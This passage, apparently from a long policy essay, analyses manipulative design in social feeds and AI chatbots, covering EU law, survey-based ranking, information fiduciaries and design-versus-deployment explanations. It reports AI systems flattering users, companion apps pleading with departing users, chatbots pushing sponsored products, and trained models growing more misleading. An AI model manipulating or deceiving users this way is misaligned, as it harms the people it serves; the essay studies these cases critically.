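The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It is not yet law, and Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had not taken positions when it was proposed. The act would apply 12 months after it enters into force, so even if the two agreed by the end of 2027, companies would not have to comply until late 2028.

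Article 10 of the proposal would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces to every trader with an online interface, including the lender with the chatbot. An annex would prohibit ten dark patterns in all circumstances, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The ban on repeated attempts might cover a companion app that keeps pleading with a user who has said goodbye. The Commission could add to the list without a new law.

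As Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, the proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", so consumer law would clearly cover the decision to watch another video as well as the decision to buy something. According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), this proposal and the KIDS Act, a related proposal for children, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

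For adults, however, Article 17 would mostly require an off switch for features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and streaks (counts of consecutive days of use). The Commission decided against having them off by default, partly to avoid disrupting business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that this leaves users to protect themselves from features that companies test and profit from. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. That group already favoured regulation, so the figure is weak evidence of what the public wants.

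Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, replied that many adults like such features, for example streaks that help them exercise or learn a language. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports her answer and a Green MEP's fear that the controls will become another "stupid cookie banner". Virkkunen's examples are good reasons to let adults keep streaks, but adults who want them could turn them on. The default matters most for people who never open the settings.

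### Is the harm threshold too high?

The Commission estimates that its Digital Fairness Act proposals could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. Spread across about 450 million people, that is roughly €30 each. Most of these losses would fall far below "significant harm" to any one person, so Article 5 of the AI Act would not cover them even if AI caused them all. A company could take €30 from each of a million customers through small manipulations and argue that it had not significantly harmed any of them.

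Regulators might be able to count small harms, because Article 5(1)(a) covers significant harm to a group as well as to a person, and the preamble allows harm to accumulate. But it is unclear whether a million small losses add up to significant harm to a group. Defenders of the threshold can also argue that a ban with very large fines should be reserved for serious cases, since the DSA and consumer law deal with the rest. That argument depends on those other laws being effective. Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission that existing law already addresses the harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech*, but the exclusions in Article 25 of the DSA and the spread of dark patterns suggest otherwise.

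### Can anyone prove distortion?

A regulator would struggle to show what one person would have done without the manipulation, but experiments can show this for a group. In the bookselling experiment, the instruction to persuade raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book from 26.8% to 61.2%. If persuasion deterred nobody from choosing a sponsored book, about 56% of those who chose one (34.4 ÷ 61.2) would otherwise have chosen something else. Nobody can tell which people these were, but that might not matter, because the Act also covers distorting the behaviour of a group.

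Regulators would still need access to the system or to the company's own experiments. A feed is harder to test than a shop, because its effects may take months to appear and there is no agreed baseline for what a user would have wanted. Evidence of a company's objective would help, since the Act does not require the distortion to have happened if the company aimed for it. The lender's instruction to invent deadlines would be such evidence, but there might be no comparable evidence if a feed learned to exploit dieters by itself.

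The term "addictive design" raises a similar difficulty. ITIF (2026), a think tank, argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that no clinical evidence shows the listed features cause it, and that books and television could also count as addictive if the test is "excessive" use. Researchers have indeed not measured how much harm each feature causes, but a law on consumer choice doesn't need a medical diagnosis. People who set binding limits on their own phone use have shown that they want help cutting down, and an off switch helps them do so without stopping anyone from watching.

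### Is ordinary advertising at risk?

Most advertising tries to influence people through their feelings and habits, and AI now tailors much of it to the individual. A broad reading of "manipulative" could therefore cover a large part of the industry, and Klenk's definition, which is based on indifference, probably would.

Article 5 is much narrower. The AI Act's preamble states that common and legitimate commercial practices, including advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. Under the guidelines, the same is true of personalised advertisements that only reflect a user's preferences. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a company can also cite its compliance with the DSA and data protection law as evidence that it complies with Article 5. Showing running shoes to a runner is therefore unlikely to breach Article 5, but using a system to find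 people in debt and offer them ruinous loans could. Cases in between are less certain, because whether a practice is "legitimate" depends partly on consumer rules that the EU is now rewriting.

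## Remedies: ranking by what users say they want, and a duty of loyalty

The EU's rules mostly prohibit certain kinds of influence. Two other remedies would change a system's purpose. A company can rank by what users say they want, or the law can require it to put its users' interests first.

### Adding survey answers to the ranking score

Platforms have far fewer survey answers than clicks, so they have to predict how everyone else would have answered. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company does this for short videos. Each day Meta asks a random sample of viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they just saw matches their interests. It reduces the answers to two classes and trains a small model to predict them from predictions the main ranking system already makes. The predicted answer then raises or lowers each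 video's score, even if nobody has rated that video.

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, give the formula for a similar system at Meta. Their survey asked how likely viewers were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. If p is the predicted chance of a positive answer, then

Final score = base score + α, when p is above 0.76

Final score = base score − β × (0.38 − p), when p is below 0.38

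Videos between the two thresholds keep their base score. The company chooses α and β. In this invented example, α is 0.05 and β is 0.5.

| Video | Base score | p | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooks quarrelling | 1.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 − (0.5 × 0.20) = 0.90 |
| Tour of a kitchen | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Recipe | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95 |

The survey reverses the order. But if the company sets α at 0.01 and β at 0.1, the quarrel still ranks first with 0.98 and the recipe last with 0.91. A company can therefore truthfully say that it uses surveys in its ranking while giving them too little weight to change the order.

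The predictions are also rough. When Meta's earlier rules of thumb identified a video as matching a viewer's interests, they were right 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the new model. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. One would expect some improvement in the ratings, because Meta had trained the model on the same survey question.

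### What the survey asks, and when

*On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) explains why YouTube uses surveys. YouTube added watch time to its ranking in 2012 because people were clicking on videos that did not deliver what their titles promised. Views immediately fell by 20%. But watch time was also flawed, and one of the people who built the system admits in the post to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". A model predicts ratings for viewers who were not surveyed.

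YouTube says its system has no set formula, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings count. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, has argued that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being.

High ratings can also conflict with other aims. YouTube demotes videos claiming that the Earth is flat, even though it says some viewers may be very satisfied with them. In the Twitter audit, ranking by stated preference reduced hostility mainly by removing the other side's tweets.

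*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) is the best public account of how platforms use surveys. It draws on leaked and published evidence and on a workshop with academics and staff from seven platforms, five of which already used surveys about individual items. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers, so the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation.

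The wording of the question affects the answers. Participants found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and "worth your time" is a low bar. Some platforms had also tried different wordings until they found an innocuous question whose answers would justify demoting content they already considered bad. This may improve the feed, but it means the company partly chooses what its users appear to want.

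Bakhshi and colleagues predicted whether people would come back the next day from their past activity and other data, then added the answer to one survey question. Asking whether people intended to return raised the accuracy from 78% to 83%. Asking whether the video was worth the viewer's time left it at 78%, and asking about interests made no significant difference. A company that chose questions by how well they predict whether users keep coming back would therefore ask about the intention to return and discard "worth your time", even though the latter comes closest to asking about the user's own good. But one day is a short period, and someone whose time was well spent may have no reason to return tomorrow.

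People answer surveys about single videos before they know the consequences of watching them. The thumbs-up ratings that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic had a similar weakness. The woman who neglected her laundry might have given every clip five stars and still regretted the hour. Some platforms ask about the whole previous session when a user next opens the app, so if she came back, they could record her regret.

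### Whether keeping users means serving them

Former platform employees and researchers writing for Lawfare reject the view that companies care only about engagement. They argue that a company must also make its platform healthy and enjoyable if it wants the platform to last. If they are right, a company that plans far enough ahead will serve its users out of self-interest.

Facebook's test of sending fewer notifications supports this argument. In a post quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), five Meta data scientists describe sending some users only a few notifications, such as those a model expected them to rate 5 out of 5. These users visited Facebook less at first, but over the year-long experiment their use slowly recovered and finally rose above that of people who received the usual number. Their satisfaction also improved. Meta's 2020 presentation on teenagers had linked fewer notifications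 to less time spent, which was evidently not true of Facebook's users over a full year.

Instagram saw a similar result when it stopped choosing notifications by how likely users were to click on them and began sending only those likely to change what users did. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications without any decline in engagement.

Low-quality content can also increase use at first and reduce it later. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that removed several quality measures, including one against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these people were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than the comparison group's.

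Companies usually decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks of testing. A team following that schedule would have kept the notifications, the clickbait and the tabloid videos, all of which would have reduced activity in the long run. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) likewise argue in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* that short-sighted optimisation deprives users of much of the long-term value that recommenders could provide.

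These tests are good evidence that companies can misjudge their own interests, but weaker evidence that a company's interests, correctly judged, match its users'. Cunningham (2023) observes in *Ranking by Engagement* that platforms rank by engagement because it increases retention. Twitter kept one group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and by 2022 they were seeing about 38% fewer tweets a day than other users. A company that wants retention therefore has reason to send fewer notifications, but also to use the ranking that showed Twitter's users angrier political tweets than they wanted. More visits may also reflect habit instead of benefit, as with Facebook's daily count of users in 2018.

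A direct measure of well-being would be better, but ranking changes rarely move it enough to guide decisions. Cunningham and colleagues report that these changes typically shift such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in general well-being, although well-being was the stated reason for the change.

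In the simulations, recommenders with a long horizon had a stronger incentive to change people's tastes. A company that rewards its system for retention might therefore need a safeguard, such as a penalty for shifting tastes in ways that depart from those considered safe.

### Five feeds with a different aim

Researchers have also tested ranking objectives that no platform had chosen. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to experiment with what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. A control group kept the platforms' own ranking, and the others got one of five alternatives, three of which had won a competition.

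| Alternative | What it did | Effect on affective polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank bridging | Raised posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank bridging, downrank toxic | Did the same and lowered insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
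| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Add news | Inserted items from 95 credible news sources | −0.044 |

Together, the five alternatives reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how people felt about their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because they liked their own party less.

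The commercial effect was small and differed between platforms. People spent 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms do not always have to choose between what is good for society and what is good for business. On X, a less divisive feed might have been more profitable. The extension worked only in desktop browsers, so the researchers may have missed changes in how people used their phones.

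Users' own reports did not clearly show that the alternative feeds served them better. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 standard deviations), and the feeds had no effect on their well-being or knowledge of the news. The drop came mainly from "add news" and "challenging stereotypes", perhaps because news is often unpleasant and these feeds included posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow. "Uprank bridging, downrank toxic" was the most promising of the five, because it reduced polarisation without significantly worsening people's experiences. But reducing polarisation was the researchers' aim, and a user who wants to read angry posts about the other party could reasonably say that the researchers' feed did not serve her either.

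### Controls that few people use

A platform could let users steer their feeds instead of deciding what is good for them. The Mozilla Foundation found that people watch YouTube videos they do not want recommended again, including "guilty pleasures" and clickbait. It wants YouTube to give more weight to users' explicit feedback.

Most people never give explicit feedback about what they want to see. At most of the platforms in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop, only a few per cent of users used any control other than the follow button. Research at Twitter in 2022 found that 1% to 10% of users opted out of the algorithmic feed. Prompts and more visible buttons can help, and one platform increased participation as much as tenfold.

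A setting's default can matter more than the setting itself. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Neither figure measures how many people want to see likes, since some of the 35% may never have noticed the setting. But the gap suggests that whoever sets the default decides for about a third of users.

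Feedback from a minority of users can improve everyone's feed. Facebook trained a model on signals such as clicks on the "X" in the corner of a post to predict what other people would dislike. Ratings of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%, and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%. Platforms have to guard against abuse, though, because some people report or block posts to hide them from others.

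Choi and Lee (2026), in *Tasteply*, offer users a map of their own interests. The prototype builds a feed for the social network Bluesky. A user moves a cursor between her interests, such as work and humour, and a slider sets how strongly her general taste counts:

Score = similarity to the chosen interests × (similarity to general taste)^γ

Suppose post A scores 0.8 for the chosen interests and 0.5 for general taste, and post B scores 0.6 and 0.9. With γ at 0, A ranks higher, by 0.8 to 0.6, but with γ at 1, B ranks higher, by 0.54 to 0.40. Only five people tried the prototype, all of them researchers in human-computer interaction, and one could barely see a difference between nearby positions on the map. The prototype shows that users can be given this kind of control, but we can't tell from so small and specialized a group whether ordinary users would make the effort to use it.

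### Platforms as information fiduciaries

Surveys and controls leave the company free to decide how much its users' wishes count. The second remedy, a duty of loyalty, would limit that freedom. A patient has to tell her doctor private things and cannot check most of his advice. The law therefore treats the doctor as a fiduciary, someone who must act in another person's interests. He may charge for his work, but he may not exploit what he learns about her.

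The law professor Jack Balkin argues that people depend on digital companies in a similar way. He defines an information fiduciary as a person or business with special duties concerning the information it obtains through its relationship with someone (quoted in Haupt, *Platforms as Trustees*, 2020). In an essay summarised in *Fiduciaries* (2020), Balkin explains that companies use this information to predict and control what people do and to sell access to them. He would give the companies duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty towards their users.

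A duty of loyalty matters most in cases of manipulation. Meta's staff knew that teenagers were highly sensitive to approval and novelty. Under such a duty, the company could use that knowledge to protect teenagers, but not to choose the notifications they would find hardest to ignore. In principle, a court could find a breach without establishing that the influence was hidden or measuring how much of a teenager's depression it had caused.

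The idea quickly became popular. More than a dozen Democratic senators introduced a bill based on it in December 2018. David Pozen, one of the idea's main critics, wrote on Balkin's blog, Balkinization (2019), that even Mark Zuckerberg had "sounded supportive notes".

### Two masters

Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubt that a company like Facebook could be loyal to its users. In LPE Project's *Symposium*, they point out that the directors of a listed company, unlike most doctors and lawyers, already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders. Suppose that ending late-night notifications would help teenagers sleep but cost the company $50 million a year. Directors loyal to shareholders might keep the notifications even though loyalty to users would mean ending them.

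Pozen told the Los Angeles Review of Books that shareholders would usually win. Many large platforms are incorporated in Delaware, where a court has said that directors must "treat stockholder welfare as the only end" within the limits of their legal discretion.

*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, replies that this misdescribes corporate law. Directors have to pursue profit within the law, so they could not legitimately serve shareholders by breaking a statute that required loyalty to users. Listed asset managers already have duties to the clients whose money they invest as well as to their own shareholders.

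The reply is partly convincing, and Pozen agrees that a reform would work if it left directors no legal choice. But he thinks this would be the kind of heavy-handed regulation that supporters of the fiduciary model hope to avoid. The dispute is therefore largely about how specific the duty would be. A law against sending teenagers notifications at night leaves directors far less room to follow shareholders' wishes than a general instruction to be loyal does.

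Khan and Pozen's objection about the business model is harder to answer. Clients pay an asset manager to look after their money, but advertisers pay Facebook for its users' attention. A strict duty of loyalty might outlaw much of that business, and a loose one might change little. Khan and Pozen also fear that such a duty would encourage complacency about the platforms' power and distract lawmakers from stronger regulation.

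LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties* treats Balkin's framework as a useful model for legislation, but objects that fiduciary relationships are exceptional and would cover too few of the companies that exploit personal data. But *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* considers national legislation unlikely in the near term because the federal government is moving towards deregulation.

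### An assistant that works for its user

Balkin's original examples were companies such as Facebook, Google, Twitter and Uber. An AI assistant resembles a lawyer or a doctor more closely than a feed does, because people tell it what they need, ask it for advice and increasingly let it act for them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization*, warn that when an assistant phrases what it says as advice, commercial influence may look more like manipulation than advertising. They expect users to accept paid content only under certain conditions, such as that the sponsorship is clear and that promotion does not override limits the user has set.

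An assistant's loyalty would be easier to check than a feed's. An auditor could give a travel assistant the same request many times, with and without a commission for one airline. If the assistant recommends that airline more often with the commission, the commission is the cause. Most of the models that researchers told to favour sponsored flights would probably have failed such a test. Feeds have no equivalent test, because nobody knows what a perfectly loyal feed would show.

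The duty would have to depend on the AI assistant's role. Customers do not expect a shop's chatbot to recommend a rival, just as they do not expect a salesperson to. They have better reason to expect impartial advice from a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and OpenAI already promises that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. A duty of loyalty would prevent OpenAI from dropping that promise if advertising income became more important.

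Even a loyal assistant would need to know what its user wants. Liu and colleagues ask whether it should serve her immediate desires, her explicit instructions, her earlier commitments or its own estimate of her well-being. Suppose she tells it in the morning to keep her away from videos until the laundry is done, and in the evening, with the laundry still not done, she asks for one clip. It could remind her of the morning's instruction and then play the clip, as a lawyer may warn a client against a decision and still carry it out.

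## Design, deployment or the nature of the technology: what the cases show

How well each of these remedies works depends on what causes manipulation. Ranking by survey answers should help if developers have chosen the wrong objective, and a duty of loyalty should help if companies put their systems to bad uses. But both may be less effective if any system that learns from people's responses tends to manipulate them, or if competition pushes every company to copy its worst rival. Philosophers have long debated the more general question of whether a technology can be good or bad in itself or only in how people use it.

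### The case for blaming the operator

The philosopher Joseph Pitt argues that technology is neutral, and he endorses the slogan that guns don't kill, people do. According to Miller's reconstruction in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Pitt reasons that if a device contained a value in any interesting sense, somebody should be able to find it by examining the device, and he thinks nobody can. An engineer who looks for a value in the drawing of a bridge will find only numbers, such as the height of the arch. Pitt accepts that engineers weigh cost against safety, but he thinks this shows only that human decisions involve values, which nobody doubts. He also thinks that people who blame machines are avoiding responsibility for their own choices.

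This view fits the bookselling experiment well. The same chatbots described sponsored books neutrally or pushed them, depending on the researchers' instructions. A shop that told its chatbot to push sponsored books would be responsible for the result.

Pitt's view that technology is neutral fits feeds less well, because it depends on separating a tool from its use. A feed cannot order posts until somebody has chosen the weights, so it has no unused state like that of a hammer lying in a drawer. Pitt could reply that choosing weights is already a use of neutral software. But then most of what engineers call design would count as use, and his disagreement with Miller would be largely about words.

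### Values in objectives and features

Miller answers that people can often identify an artefact's values by asking what its features are for. For example, high dividers between the seats of a city bench stop homeless people from lying down. He proposes that an artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, needs certain features to perform that function effectively, and has those features for no other good reason.

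A subscription that takes one click to start and six screens to cancel meets these conditions, since the extra screens are hard to justify except as a way to keep people from leaving. Autoplay doesn't meet them, because it also suits someone listening to music while cooking. Facebook's five points for an angry reaction probably don't either, because staff had a separate reason for the high weight, namely that choosing an emoji takes more effort than clicking like. Miller offers his principle only as a sufficient condition, so autoplay and the anger weight might still carry values. But it is much easier to identify a dark pattern with the principle than a bad ranking formula.

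Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, agrees with Miller's conclusion but not with his arguments against Pitt. Heyndels points out that an artefact is more than a physical object, because people make it to do something. Historians can study what its makers intended, and social scientists can study effects that nobody intended. One of his examples is a camera that followed a white woman's face but not a black man's. This approach suits the evidence on Facebook better than a search for motives does, because staff could establish that the anger weight was helping misinformation without finding anyone who had wanted it to.

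Engineers who accept that values get into technology can try to choose them deliberately through value-sensitive design, which involves stating the values a product should serve and considering them throughout development. Miller mentions a game for teaching girls to program, whose design documents named autonomy and gender equity. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly lists human agency among its values for chatbots. But OpenAI's sycophantic update showed that a document cannot guarantee how a system will behave.

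### Technologies that favour an outcome

Winner (1986), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, makes two claims, the more modest of which is that the arrangement of a device can settle a dispute between groups of people. His best-known example is a set of bridges over the parkways of Long Island, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. He says the planner Robert Moses built them low to keep out twelve-foot buses, and with them the poor and black New Yorkers who relied on public transport. Historians have disputed this story, but if it is true, it supports the design explanation, since Moses could have built higher bridges.

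The stronger claim is that some technologies require, or are at least strongly compatible with, a particular social arrangement, whatever their owners want. An atom bomb requires a strict chain of command under any government. Advocates of solar power say it suits local control, but a large company can run it too. When a technology and an arrangement usually occur together, Winner asks whether the cause is "intractable properties in the things themselves" or an institution pursuing its own purposes.

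For feeds and chatbots, the intractable property would be that they learn from people's responses. The argument runs as follows:

1. The system's reward depends on how a person responds.
2. Her response depends on what the system offers and on her mood, beliefs and tastes.
3. What the system offers can change her mood, beliefs and tastes.
4. Some ways of increasing the reward therefore work by changing her.
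5. A system that searches widely enough will find these ways, and will use them when they pay better than offering what she already wants.

Replacing clicks with survey answers does not avoid the problem, because a system can also influence what people say in surveys.

The first four steps are hard to deny, but they prove less than they seem to, because a system can change a user in ways she welcomes. A language app, for example, may give a learner a taste for Portuguese that she is grateful for. Whether the fifth step holds depends on how far ahead the system plans and how freely it can experiment. The systems YouTube has described were limited in at least one of these ways.

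El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a version of this argument with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each task, a model produced two drafts, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 simulated people who chose between them. The model then trained on the winning draft. In some runs it also learned to predict the audience's comments. Misleading or otherwise harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, although the models had instructions to be truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches, in 520 of 925 choices.

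Most of the harmful content was rare to begin with. When the Llama model learned from comments as well as choices, misrepresentation rose from 2.28% of its pitches to 2.60%. The largest relative increase was in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.66% to 4.79%. But disinformation in Llama's posts fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same training. Training a model to win people over thus usually made it less honest, but not always. The link is more like the one between solar power and local control, which fit together well, than the one between the bomb and the chain of command it requires.

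### Harm that nobody chose

Explanations based on design and deployment attribute harm to someone's bad choice. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue that some harms have no such cause. They mention the theory that railways helped cause the First World War because armies depended on interlocking timetables, so governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still debate the theory, but it illustrates what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call a structural risk, which would stay about the same if any one participant behaved better.

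Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, show how competition between apps could produce such a risk. In their model, making an app more addictive lowers its overall value to the user but raises what she gains from each extra minute, so she is less keen to join but spends more time on it once she has. In one version, an app is worth 1 − e^(d − a) to her, where a is the hours she spends on it and d is its addictiveness. Suppose, for illustration, that she has four hours a day and that using an app takes no effort. She does best to divide her time so that a − d is the same for every app.

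| Apps available | Addictiveness | Hours on each | Total value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Two | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 | 1.73 |
| Two | 1 and 0 | 2.5 and 1.5 | 1.55 |
| Two | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 1.26 |
| Two | 1.38 and 1.38 | 2 and 2 | 0.93 |

A single app gets all four hours anyway, so the model includes the assumption that it will not become addictive, as it would gain nothing. With two apps, either can win an extra half hour by becoming more addictive. When both do so, each is back to two hours and the user is worse off. They stop increasing their addictiveness at about 1.38, because beyond that she would drop one of them. By then she is worse off than with only one app. Neither company could help her much by holding back, since she would spend more of her time on the other app.

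Competition can also make apps less addictive if the user has plenty of spare time, because rival apps then have to be less addictive to persuade her to join. Charging a fixed price instead of selling attention removes the addictiveness altogether, but users do not always benefit. If the values in the table are in dollars, two subscription apps could each charge about $0.75, which is what each adds for someone who already has the other. The user would be left with $0.23, less than she gets from two free and addictive apps. The model also assumes that she knows how addictive an app is before she joins, but many people do not.

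El and Zou attribute their results to market competition, but they did not compare different market conditions. Each model competed against its own drafts, and a monopolist that wanted more sales could train a model in the same way. Their experiment is therefore better evidence about the effects of training objectives than about the effects of competition.

### Running the tests

Researchers can compare these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If harm falls when a developer keeps the technology but gives it another objective, design was at least part of the cause. If it falls when an operator gives the same system other instructions, deployment was part of the cause. To test whether competition contributes, researchers would keep the system and its instructions the same and change the market, for example how companies earn money or what their rivals may do. If the harm comes from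 the nature of the technology, some of it will remain after all of these changes. This explanation is the hardest to confirm because nobody can try every possible objective.

| Case | What changed | Result | Explanation supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's anger weight | Objective | Less misinformation, same activity | Design |
| Switching off the algorithm on Facebook and X | Objective | Different posts, no significant change in attitudes | Design, for what people see |
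| Simulated recommenders | Objective | Smaller shifts in taste, about 30% less engagement | Design |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Training | The worst flattery stopped, some probably remained | Design, perhaps nature |
| Companion apps' farewells | Nothing; six apps compared | Manipulative replies ranged from 0% to 59% | Design or deployment |
| Shopping assistants | Instructions | Sponsored choices rose from 27% to 61% | Deployment |
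| American lawsuits | Limits on teenagers' use | No measured effect yet | None yet |
| EU rules | Legal duties | No measured effect yet | None yet |
| Survey ranking and alternative feeds | Objective | Better ratings in one test, slightly less polarisation in another | Design, with small effects |

In every case where somebody changed a system's objective, training or instructions and measured the result, the system's output changed. This is good evidence that these systems can behave in more than one way. The evidence that design affects users is weaker, since their attitudes and well-being changed little or not at all in most of the feed experiments.

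The cases differ in who makes the harmful choice. Facebook both builds and runs its feed, so there is no outside operator whose instructions could be changed. Instructing shopping assistants to persuade had a large effect, which did not differ significantly across five models. But when researchers only suggested favouring sponsored airlines, some models complied far more often than others. An operator's influence therefore depends on how the developer trained the model.

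Companion apps are the least settled case, since nobody outside the companies knows whether the pleading comes from instructions, training or copied human talk.

The best evidence that the nature of the technology causes manipulation comes from attempts to remove one bad behaviour while keeping the same reward. When researchers filtered out a booking chatbot's lies, it learned to talk users out of making bookings. In simulations, even recommenders that looked only one step ahead shifted people's tastes. We would expect both results if systems tend to find some way to influence people. But both systems were still rewarded for approval or engagement, so a different reward might have prevented the problem.

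No case tests the effect of the market. A comparison became possible in February 2026, when OpenAI began testing advertisements on some ChatGPT plans. Asking the same questions on plans with and without advertisements, before and after that date, would show whether the new income had affected the answers, provided the plans used the same model. Meta's settlement with 47 states also makes a comparison possible, because its strictest limits take effect only if rival platforms accept similar terms. Competition is already an unlikely explanation for Facebook's counting of angry reactions, since Facebook lost no activity to its rivals when it stopped counting them.

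### Who is responsible

If the operator's instructions are to blame, a shop that tells its chatbot to push sponsored books is responsible, and the chatbot's developer can say it only supplied a tool. Miller notes that weapons companies use the same defence. He also worries that engineers who believe technology is neutral will leave moral questions to their customers. His extreme example is Albert Speer, Nazi Germany's armaments minister, who admitted to exploiting technicians' "often blind devotion" to their tasks.

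The flight experiment weakens this defence, because a developer can run the same test on its own model before releasing it. If a developer finds that its model will promote payday loans to people in financial trouble and sells it to lenders anyway, the developer shares responsibility with any lender that uses the model for this purpose.

Pitt reasonably worries that people will blame machines for their own choices, but saying that a feed carries values doesn't require blaming the feed. Heyndels traces the values in technology to what people intended or culpably failed to notice. He adds that people who create new technologies for many users have a heavy responsibility to look for possible harm. The companies behind companion apps may not have known how often their chatbots pleaded with users to stay, but they could have found out in an afternoon by testing how the chatbots responded when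 a user said goodbye.

A company can also point to competition, saying that if it had made its app less compelling, its users would have gone to a rival and been no better off. This may be true, and it is a good argument for rules that bind the whole industry, but it does not excuse harm that the company could have prevented at no cost to itself.

### What a regulator can order

Winner distinguishes between deciding whether to adopt a technology and deciding which features it should have. If manipulation is inherent in personalised feeds, better features will not remove it, and lawmakers have to decide who should have such feeds. California's law comes close to this by prohibiting personalised recommendations for minors unless their parents agree. If the problem is design, a court can order changes to particular features, as the New Mexico judge did with notifications and like counts. If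 the problem is deployment, a law can prohibit certain instructions, such as telling a chatbot to invent deadlines, without requiring changes to the model.

A structural problem requires rules for every competitor. The New Mexico judge said he left autoplay in place partly because he had power over Meta but not over TikTok. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say such rules need agreement on the problem and on where to draw the line, a way to check compliance, and credible penalties. A national government can provide these more easily on its own than by agreement with other governments. It can set the same rules for every app its residents use, even if the app operates worldwide.

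Regulators can waste effort if they choose the wrong explanation. A ban on telling chatbots to flatter people would have done little about GPT-4o, which became more sycophantic through training. A rule about how developers train models might not stop a shop from instructing an honest model to sell.

### Whether a fix lasts

Miller thinks values in technology matter mainly because technology lasts. New York's subway excludes many disabled people because of decisions its builders made long ago, and making all of it accessible now would mean digging much of it up. Software is easier to change. Facebook could reduce the anger weight to zero without rebuilding anything, and OpenAI restored an older version of GPT-4o in about a day.

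Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, argue that social media algorithms differ from Moses' bridges because a bridge stays the same and so discriminates consistently, whereas a feed adjusts continually to what its users do. This makes a harmful feed easier to correct, but the correction is less secure. A company can restore an old weight as quickly as it removed it, or a new prediction can have the same effect. An order to set one weight to zero might be obsolete within months. An order that specifies a result and requires regular independent audits should last longer, though results are harder to define.

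The effects of an algorithm may also outlast it, as the follow lists on X suggest. Publishers and political parties that have learned to write angry posts may keep writing them for a while after they stop working. Longo and Coeckelbergh accept that platforms also have more durable parts, such as their moderation policies and the actions their interfaces allow.

Winner observes that people have the most freedom to shape a technology when they first introduce it. Later, money, equipment and habit make their early choices hard to reverse. If he is right, rules for advertising in chatbots are easier to introduce now than they will be in ten years, when whole businesses may depend on chatbots' recommendations. But lawmakers know less about the harm now than they will then, and could prohibit the wrong thing.

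### Are these only levels of one account?

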